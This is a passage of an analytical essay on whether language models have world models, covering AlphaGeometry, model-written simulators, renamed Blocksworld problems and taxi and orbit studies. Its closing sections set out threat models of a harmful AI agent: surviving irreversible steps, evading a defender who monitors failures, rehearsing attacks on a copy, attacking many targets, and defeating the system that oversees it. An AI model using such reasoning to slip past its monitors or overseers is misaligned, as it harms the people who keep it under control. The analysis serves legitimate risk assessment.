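Its deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if X, then Y". It also turns equal angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and combines them. For example, it deduces that b = d from a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d. The engine alternates between the rules and the algebra until it proves the theorem or can deduce nothing new, which usually takes seconds or minutes.

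The engine can't introduce new points. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds D, the midpoint of BC, and compares triangles ABD and ACD. AlphaGeometry's language model only proposes new points like D. After each proposal, the engine tries the proof again, and the two steps repeat. The search keeps up to 512 of the most promising sets of points.

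The engine therefore both verifies and solves, and the model has to get only a few points right instead of every step of a proof.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from older hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's model had only 151 million parameters and learned from no human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the engine on them. For each theorem the engine found, they traced back which facts the proof had used. If the proof relied on a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with added points.

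The model's knowledge thus came from the engine and closely fitted it. Without training on the engine's ordinary deductions, the system solved only 21 problems. GPT-4 had learned from far more varied text but added only one problem to the engine's score. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports modest gains from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same role, mostly on easier problems that needed at most one extra point.

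### Solving the problems without a language model

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, needs no proposals. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows. In principle it can settle all 30 problems, but the equations can become too large for a computer's memory.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran it on a laptop and solved 15. It solved all but one of these within five seconds, and they included two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, close to the average of 22.9 for human silver medallists. AlphaGeometry's score drops to 21 when its search keeps only 8 sets of points instead of 512.

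In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) still added points, but chose them at random instead of with a language model. Their program added points such as the midpoint of two points or the intersection of two lines, then ran a deduction engine. The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. With up to 4,096 random attempts per problem, it solved 25.

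Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with solving only 24 problems, because one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. The engine was therefore not a perfectly sound verifier in practice.

If trying random points solves a problem half the time within 4,096 attempts, the kp bound implies that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is at least about 1 in 8,000. Random choice can reach that p because the candidates are short and the engine does the rest of the proof.

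Hand-written rules for choosing points raised the score to 28. The program assigns coordinates to everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences. If three lines meet at one point, or the midpoint of a segment lies on an unrelated circle, that point becomes a candidate. The program then chooses at random from these candidates and some purely random points.

The rules encode the mathematical advice that a point with two unrelated properties is often worth adding. The rest of the information comes from the coordinates, which show facts that hold in the diagram before anyone has proved them. The older rules that Trinh and colleagues tested instead followed fixed patterns, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present. Like DENDRAL's chemistry rules, such rules are world knowledge in the proposer, though not in a language model.

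On a harder set of 409 problems, random points solved 204 with 2,048 attempts per problem and 218 with 8,192. The rules solved 263 with 2,048 attempts, so using them helped more than making four times as many random attempts. Random points solved none of the 22 hardest problems, even with 8,192 attempts, while the rules solved two with that many.

AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409 problems, but this is weak evidence about its language model, because Duan's engine was about 24 times faster and AlphaGeometry's search kept only 16 sets of points to fit the available hardware. Duan and colleagues did not combine AlphaGeometry's model with their own engine, which would have tested the model directly. Their results show that medal-level scores on the original 30 problems don't require a language model, but they don't show that random points are as good as a trained model's.

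### What the engine leaves to the model

A better language model still helps when the engine is good. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved both parts and solved 42 of 50 IMO problems, including all of the original 30. The new engine alone solved 16. On the 26 problems that needed extra points, a model that always chose its most probable continuation solved 2, and 32 varied samples solved 9. The rest needed a larger search, in which several models worked in parallel and shared the facts the engine proved.

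Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve involve advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues say that proofs without these techniques could exist but would be longer and need more extra points. The language model would then have to propose those points to make up for the techniques that people left out of the engine. Another six problems, including those with inequalities, could not be expressed in the system's language.

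Geometry suits this approach unusually well because a short list of rules covers so much of it. But a system no longer needs a rule-based engine to achieve gold-medal results at the Olympiad as a whole. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that systems from Google and OpenAI reached that standard in 2025 with proofs in ordinary language, each earning full marks on five problems.

### Checkers that a model writes

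People wrote the geometry engines, so the engines can contain knowledge that the language model never had. If a model writes its own checker, the first draft can contain only what the model could already state from its training and its prompt. This checker may still be useful, because it applies a rule the same way every time and a search algorithm can run it thousands of times. Tests can also expose its mistakes, and every correction adds information from outside the model.

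In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), a language model drafts descriptions of a planning domain in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes. For a household robot, a description might state that picking up a cup requires an empty hand. Validation software reports errors, and human experts add corrections in ordinary language, which the model turns into changes to the PDDL. Once an action's description is correct, nobody has to repeat the correction for each new plan.

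Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their holiday-planning task. After minor repairs to syntax and function calls, these critics worked as well as human-written ones. Without critics, the three models they tested as planners produced valid plans less than 9% of the time, though GPT-4-Turbo was not one of the three. Writing a program that adds up the cost of a holiday is much easier than planning one within a budget.

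But people had already decided what to check. The published prompt describes the itinerary format and the available databases, and includes instructions to add up the transport, meal and accommodation costs for everyone travelling. The model had to translate this specification into code, but it didn't have to work out what makes a holiday plan valid.

### Game simulators for a search algorithm

A simulator can reject bad moves, and a search algorithm can also use it to look ahead. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) calls such a program a code world model and accepts it if it reproduces every recorded change in the environment. The program is an external model of the game, whatever internal representation the language model has.

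Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used this method on ten games, four of which they invented so that no code for them could be in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five randomly played games, and wrote a simulator in Python. Software tested the simulator against the records and returned any errors for the model to correct. During play, Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm, used the simulator to try 1,000 continuations before each move.

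One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and had the same rules and records. Another used the same search with the game's true code. The table shows results from 200 matches against each opponent for the five games without hidden information.

| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins–losses against the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
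| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |

Connect four is the clearest success. When the model played directly, it lost every match to a search that used code the model had written, and almost none of those losses were due to illegal moves. The search had no extra information about the game, only more computation.

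The chess and backgammon results, by contrast, provide little evidence about Gemini's strategy, because a player who failed to make a legal move forfeited and the software did not list the legal moves. Gemini could write down the rules accurately enough for a program to follow them, but it couldn't reliably follow them itself.

The method worked less well on games with hidden information, where the model also had to write code to estimate the opponent's cards. On gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the simulator still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls to the model.

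### Rules that the tests miss

Lehrach and colleagues describe search with the written code as similar in quality to search with the true code, but in backgammon, search with the written code lost 185 of 200 matches. Both sides used the same search algorithm, so the likely cause is a fault in the written code. The code had predicted 99.9% of the test transitions correctly, and this high average may have hidden the fault.

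*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure by adding a rule to a small board game. Under the rule, the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of those between competent players. If the written instructions omitted the rule, a simulator generated by a GPT-5.4 model could pass every test and still lack it.

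An agent lacking the same rule scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against a planner with the true rules, about nine percentage points below the 49.5% expected from an even match. The chance that N random test games all miss the rule is 0.975^N, which is 88% for the five games Lehrach and colleagues recorded and 8% for 100 games. Multiplying this chance by the nine-point loss gives the expected drop in score.

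In Aguilar Martín's tests, the models correctly translated the rules they were given but did not infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. Completing the written rules worked better than adding examples.

Choosing better test games can also help. In another game, a deliberately faulty program passed 8,156 checks based on random play and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. But this requires a planner that already plays the game well.

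### Learning the rules by playing

The environment can supply missing rules if the model can keep testing its program there. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that recognise legal moves in 145 text-based games. They removed any list of legal moves from the games' messages. When a program accepted an illegal move, the environment reported the error and the model revised the code. After an average of about 15 revision rounds, the programs allowed only legal moves in new test games.

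With these checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% and lost 38% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games. Illegal moves had caused 78% of Flash's losses in an earlier chess competition, so the checkers removed a major weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such checker, so the result doesn't show that Flash chose better among legal moves.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because the player must discover the rules and goals of its small games. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes a simulator of each game, checks it against everything observed so far, and plans with it. The agent fully solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. It inferred rules it had not been given, but unlike Aguilar Martín's models, it could choose actions to test its guesses.

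That agent combined several methods, so Rodionov followed it with an ablation, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The first version kept only a written description of the game. The second had to maintain a simulator, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth also received programs for checking the simulator against past observations. The fourth scored highest with both models, though sometimes narrowly, and used many more resources. Requiring a simulator without the checks was generally no better than keeping only a written description, and with GPT-5.5 it was worse.

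Using a stronger model often made more difference than changing the method. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the version with only a written description completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with checks scored higher and also succeeded with less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so they may have been in its training data. All the versions could write and run short programs, so even the one with only a written description could have tested its ideas in code.

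## Do good proposals show that the model has a world model?

When a language model writes a plan that works, it may have predicted what each step would do, or it may have pieced the plan together from similar plans in its training text, which Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Both make good plans more likely, so a high success rate doesn't show which one the model used. If a problem is changed to look unfamiliar but keeps its structure, a model that works out consequences from the rules should do nearly as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance should do much worse.

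### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld suits this test because researchers can rename everything in it without changing which plans work. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, renames the action "stack" to "act3" and the relation "on" to "pred7". Mystery Blocksworld, an older version, uses misleading words instead. The prompt still explains what each action requires and changes, and ordinary planning software does just as well with the new names.

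Language models solved far fewer Blocksworld problems when the problems were disguised. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, given only a description, solved 210 of 600 problems in Blocksworld but only 1 of 600 in Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 in the original and none in the disguised version. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to 26.

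The gap remained when GPT-4 had feedback from the plan validator VAL. With that feedback, it reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

VAL was equally reliable on both versions, so the difference must come from the proposals. The model had 16 tries per problem, counting the first answer. Even if all the problems are equally hard, each of 16 independent tries must succeed at least 10% of the time to solve 82% of them. GPT-4's single answers were right about 35% of the time with the usual names and at most 4% of the time with the disguised ones.

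This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. Models also produced more workable plans when researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other. The models seem to have known the usual steps without being able to predict how one step would affect the next.

But the test can also miss knowledge a model has. A model could represent stacks of blocks well and still fail to recognise that "act3" puts one block on top of another. It would then have to build a new representation from the rules in the prompt, which is a different ability from using one it already has.

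### Reasoning models on renamed problems

Newer models have nearly closed the gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without outside help, averaged 97% on four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised version of Logistics. The standard deviation across the four sets was one percentage point, so the Mystery Blocksworld score can't have been much below 95%.

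Those problems come from a collection that was already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. They are also small, with at most five blocks in the Blocksworld problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided both weaknesses by generating 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains. They also made a second version of the problems in which random strings replaced all the names. The models could not use tools.

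| Planner | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, lost 41% of its solutions when the names changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. On the Blocksworld problems alone, DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 with the original names and 3 with the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39.

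Recognising the disguised domains doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. With random names, it lost seven solutions in each group, out of 104 in the domains it recognised and 141 in the others. Some tests make recognition easier than it should be. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, for example, leaves the comment "Blocks planning domain" in its disguised prompt.

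Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when random strings replaced the familiar names, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This method doesn't require looking far ahead, but it does require keeping track of where every block is.

The best models can now apply rules in unfamiliar vocabulary, and Corrêa and colleagues report valid model-generated plans of more than 200 steps. Approximate retrieval of whole plans can't plausibly explain this. But the rules were in the prompt, so the results don't show that a model can learn the rules of a domain from examples. In Aguilar Martín's board-game experiments, models translated stated rules correctly but failed to infer a missing one. A reasoning model can also write down the position of each block after every move, so part of its representation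 may be in the text it produces rather than in its internal activations.

### What AlphaCode copied and what it read

AlphaCode had trained on solutions to thousands of contest problems, so its programs might have been lightly edited copies. Li and colleagues took correct programs for 16 validation problems and measured the longest stretch of text each shared with the training data. Human solutions overlapped with the training data about as much. Fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's programs had more than 600 characters in common with a contest solution, compared with about 3% of the human ones. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading the input. The team also analyzed 50 of AlphaCode's programs piece by piece and found no sign that it had copied the central logic.

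These checks rule out copying long passages but not recombination, because two programs can use the same algorithm without sharing a line of text.

Li and colleagues also tested their one-billion-parameter model on altered problem statements. On a selection of problems, 17.1% of its programs were correct with the original wording and 19.4% with a wordier version. The rate fell to 0.1% when the statement asked for the opposite, and to 3.2% when it described a related but different problem. A model that matched a few keywords to a stored solution would have kept writing the original program.

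Other experiments changed the wording of the problem statements. With 1,024 samples and ten submissions per problem, the solve rate was 13.5% with the original statements. Consistently renaming up to six variables lowered it to 12.1%, replacing seven words with synonyms lowered it to 12.5%, and moving words out of order lowered it to 8.0%. The solve rates of better models fell relatively more as the descriptions got worse, which suggests that these models used more of the detail. All of these changes are less severe than those in Mystery Blocksworld, because most of the statement keeps its ordinary meaning.

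Still, short cues had a large effect. One problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers, from 2 up to P, that leave the same remainder when they divide P. One answer that always works is 2 and P − 1, because both leave a remainder of 1. In about 2,000 samples, the model solved the problem 29 times when the prompt contained the label "number theory" and 9 times when it contained "brute force". We would expect this difference if the model retrieves methods by topic, but a human programmer would also benefit from the "number theory" hint.

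### Orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can run a similar test on scientific laws by hiding a quantity's name. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments. For ten of those moments, the prompt also gave the strength of the gravitational force on the planet, but labelled it only "outcome". The models had to fill in the outcome for the remaining moments.

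All three models had surely seen Newton's law of gravitation in training. Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and a single known value is enough to find the constant. Yet most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor. In the published prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5%, so a model could hardly infer the law from the ten values alone. It had to recognise the situation and recall the law. This was a small test of models that are now old, and it required them to write out hundreds of numbers, which is an awkward way to test whether a model knows a formula.

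The main experiment in the same study used a smaller model, trained from scratch only to predict where the planets would go next in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The team then trained it further on a few examples of the force on each planet to test whether it would generalise as Newton's law requires, and it did not. When software searched for a formula that matched the model's force predictions, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the planets' true positions, speeds and masses.

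One can predict an orbit without knowing about forces, as Kepler did by describing orbits as ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that small design choices determine which description a model learns. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

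When their model received the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it received only the last two positions, the pattern reversed and the R² for the force rose to 0.999. The model that received 100 positions made better predictions, so choosing the proposer with the highest success rate would have meant choosing the one that encoded the ellipse better than the force.

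This reply shows that the 2025 failure was partly due to how the team represented the data. It doesn't show that a model would find Newton's law without help. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. They also tested whether the force could be read from the model's activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the model would use it in a new task.

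### The map inside a taxi model

A year before the orbit study, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The models never saw a map. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

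The team then forced the taxi to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% with the legal turn that the model ranked least likely, the share fell to 6%. The model had learned to continue a good route, but it often failed to recover after a detour.

Another version, trained on random walks through the city, did far better. Even when half of its turns were replaced with the least likely legal ones, 93% of its routes were valid. But it also failed a consistency test. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. In about half of cases, this model accepted continuations after one route that it rejected after the other. The map implied by its routes contained many physically impossible streets.

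Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model because they can be easy to guess. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the game continues until the board is full. If the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, a player who ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Similarly, large language models could solve puzzles about who sits where without consistently tracking which arrangements were possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave conflicting answers about which further clues were possible.

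Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and concluded instead that it had an accurate map and used it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also change the activations to "teleport" the taxi next to its destination, and the model then chose the turn that led there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

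According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model failed because it lost track of its current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the model can confuse it with another and make a turn that doesn't exist. This happens mostly after 60 or more moves, when the destination is still far away. Such cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the signal prevented many of the errors. In the consistency test, the model had located both routes correctly in all 146 pairs the team inspected, including the 94 that failed.

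The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The detailed analysis by Beckmann and colleagues concerns the model trained on random walks, which handled detours well from the start. That analysis gives no reason to think that the shortest-route model, which broke down after a few detours, had an equally good map. The shortest-route model was excellent at its original task, so varied training seems to have mattered more than success on that task. The training method can matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that changing what the model learns to predict made it more consistent and better at handling occasional detours.

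### When general success requires a world model

There is also a mathematical argument, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), that broad enough success requires a world model. The paper considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. A world model here means a good estimate of those probabilities.

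The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, including goals that offer a choice between two sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

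The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot opens a sticking door with probability P each time it pushes. Its goal could be either to press a left button and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or to press a right button and then have it open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 30 and the robot switches from right to left at about 40, P must be about 0.4. This method doesn't require looking inside the robot, and a small set of such goals is enough.

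For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.024 if it can handle 1,001. An agent that fails 90% of the time but can handle 1,001 steps still lets us estimate P to within 0.071. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because if P is 0.01, the maximum error at 51 steps and a 10% failure rate is 0.021, about twice P. In a world like Blocksworld, where each action always has the same result, P is either 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero.

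Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem doesn't cover most proposers, because it assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a language model usually samples its answers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can only partly see. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. This is because the chances of the two results add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the buttons succeeds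 half the time without knowing anything about P. A proposer that solves a solvable problem once in 1,000 samples has a failure rate of 99.9%, far above this limit.

With a sound verifier and enough samples, the whole system's failure rate might fall below one half on every goal. The theorem would then apply to the proposer and verifier together, but it doesn't show which part contains the world model. If the verifier is a simulator, it already contains one. A search program with the true rules of a board game could meet the theorem's conditions without any language model. In Blocksworld, the rules are in the prompt, so any world model one extracts could come from the prompt. A system that submits one complete program to one judge is closer to the case of immediate goals, for which no world model is necessary.

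The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its world model, only that the agent's choices contain the information in it. Tests that change a model's activations, like those Beckmann and colleagues ran, therefore provide evidence that the theorem can't.

### How much a high success rate shows

A success rate is evidence of a world model only to the extent that a system without one would have scored lower. On questions with short answers, such a system can score well by guessing, as Pythia-160M may have done on MATH. In olympiad geometry, adding randomly chosen points to the diagram is often enough to solve a problem, because the engine deduces the rest of the proof.

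Contest programs are better evidence, since a random program almost never works and AlphaCode's programs followed the details of the problem statement. However, a model could write them by adapting known algorithms to a new description, without being able to predict what an unfamiliar program would do. In physics, even near-perfect predictions of orbits did not show whether a model had learned about forces, because it could have made the same predictions using ellipses.

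How far the problems are from the training data usually matters more than the score. GPT-4 solved 35% of Blocksworld problems but almost none once the names were changed, so its score mostly measured how familiar the problems looked. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its solutions when new problems were given random names, which is strong evidence that it can work out the consequences of rules it has just read. The open mathematics problems in OpenAI's results are further from the training data in one respect, because there was no published solution to retrieve. But the solutions may still combine known methods in new ways, and nobody has run a renaming test on them.

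Changing the task is harder for a model than changing the names. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had to adjust only slightly when a detour took it off its path, and the orbit model had to predict a force instead of a position. Both scored very well on the original task and badly on the new one. A renaming test would not have exposed either weakness, because the vocabulary stayed the same.

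This may not matter for a generate-and-test system that always gets the same kind of problem. World knowledge that works only on familiar problems can still give the proposer a high p, and the verifier catches the mistakes. A world model becomes valuable when the problems change, because it can prevent a collapse in p like the one in Mystery Blocksworld. But a low score on changed problems doesn't prove that a world model is missing. The random-walk taxi model had an accurate map of Manhattan and still made turns that don't exist.

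## What follows for the claim that language models lack the world models dangerous agents need?

An agent that set out to do serious harm would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it, so it would have to predict the effects of its actions, including how people would respond. On the sceptical view, language models can't make such predictions because they have no world model, so they can't be dangerous agents, however well they write or program.

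Kambhampati and colleagues argue in detail that models can't plan. They point to a weakness in assembling knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. People overlook this weakness when nobody carries out the plan. A model's plan for a wedding may cover everything from flowers to music and still send the photographer to the church after the couple has left. Kambhampati and colleagues also mention travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed buyers who took them for usable plans.

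They don't conclude that models are harmless. Their paper calls the rush to build agents from language models particularly concerning, since "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". An agent that can't foresee the results of its actions may be unable to take over a company's network but still able to delete the company's files. So even if the sceptical argument is right, it applies only to harm that requires a long, deliberate plan.

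### The sceptic's dilemma

One reply is that an agent doesn't have to make its own predictions if it can use a verifier. LLM-Modulo works this way, and with sound critics it returns only correct plans. If this reply is right, a model's inability to plan doesn't show that the system using it is harmless.

The sceptic has to explain why systems that pair a language model with a verifier succeed. If the model tends to propose good candidates, it encodes more knowledge of the domain than the sceptic allows. If success instead depends on the verifier discarding many bad proposals, the systems will be capable only where they can test proposals easily and often, and the danger is confined to those domains.

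The sceptic can fairly reply to the first possibility that concentrated proposals show that a model has world knowledge, not that it has a world model, as the renaming tests on GPT-4 made clear. But some harm requires only world knowledge. An intruder can follow published recipes to try well-known weaknesses on badly maintained computers, but gets stuck when the situation is new, for example when defenders respond in a way that no recipe covers.

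Newer models also do well in some new situations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, where players aren't told the rules. According to ARC Prize, it turned the unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules. It had little opportunity for trial and error, because every guess it tested in a game used up an action. Its score depended heavily on memory, though. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. These games are far simpler than a company or a government, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no world models at all.

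The second possibility also offers limited reassurance, because developers can test proposals during training, before the agent acts. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that plans approved by sound critics make good training data, although they deny that a model can improve itself with plans that only it has checked. A model trained on approved plans should need fewer tries, much as later programming systems needed far fewer samples than AlphaCode. In some cases it may no longer need the verifier. In Kambhampati's view, such training turns planning into retrieval from memory, which doesn't prove that the model can plan. But a harmful plan retrieved from memory works as well as any other if the situation is close enough to the training problems. The danger therefore extends to domains where developers could easily test proposals during training, even if the agent can't test them later.

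### Ten steps with and without retries

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. With one attempt per step, an agent needs a 93.3% chance of success at each step to have an even chance of finishing. If it can try each step up to ten times, and a sound verifier checks each try, it needs only a 23.7% chance of success per try.

This calculation assumes that a failed try does no damage. Kambhampati and colleagues say that some experiments that seem to show that models can plan are set in a "forgiving and ergodic" world, which roughly means that mistakes do little harm and the agent can always get back to where it was. Many real-world actions can't be undone, such as sending a message or setting off an alarm that a guard hears.

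The table shows an agent's chance of finishing the ten-step task when some steps allow only one try and the others allow ten.

| Steps with only one try | Agent with 23.7% per try | Agent with 93.3% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 93% |
| 2 | 3% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 in 1.8 million | 50% |

The less reliable agent depends on its retries, and a single irreversible step cuts its chances to about a quarter. The agent has to know what will work before it takes such a step. This is the strongest part of the sceptical argument, because the purpose of a world model is to predict the result of an action without trying it.

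Even reversible steps become risky if someone is watching. Suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out for good. The less reliable agent's chance of finishing then drops from 50% to 15%. Unlimited tries would raise it only to 22%, because each extra failure is another chance to be caught. Monitoring is therefore most effective against agents that rely on trial and error, since more reliable agents make fewer mistakes for a defender to notice.

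One of two ways around these limits is to practise on a copy. An intruder who knows what software a company uses could install it elsewhere and test an attack there many times before trying it once on the real system. The copy has to include whatever decides the outcome, and board-game simulators written by language models could pass every test and still lack a decisive rule. The people who watch over a program are also much harder to copy than the program itself.

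The other way is to attack many targets. An agent that must get three steps right on the first try succeeds against only 0.8% of targets in the table, but if it attacks 100 similar ones, it has a 56% chance of succeeding against at least one. This works for theft or extortion, where one victim is as good as another. It doesn't work for an agent that has only one chance to defeat a particular target, such as the only system that oversees it.

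### Long tasks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. An agent with one try at each step would need a 97.9% success rate per step to have an even chance of completing all 32. If it had up to ten tries at each step, with a checker testing each try, a 32% success rate per try would give it the same chance.

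Agents with very different levels of skill could therefore complete the simulation. Breaking into computers also suits generate-and-test unusually well, because a password or an exploit either works or doesn't, and the intruder usually finds out at once. Even if the danger is limited to tasks where an agent can test its attempts easily and often, it still includes much of cybersecurity.

Games provide a better test of getting things right the first time. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of enemies, and under the normal rules one death ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. If a run contained 25 equally dangerous fights, a model would need about a 99.6% chance of surviving each one to win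 90% of runs. But people have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so a model may be applying familiar advice. The game's rules also don't change in response to the player.

Models have done less well on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the two newer models and four others still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high benchmark scores may not carry over to real work.

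This kind of shortfall could come from poor proposals or from failing to detect mistakes. An agent that designs a confusing graphic gets no error message. It can retry any number of times, but without a verifier it has no signal for when to stop.

### Research with a score

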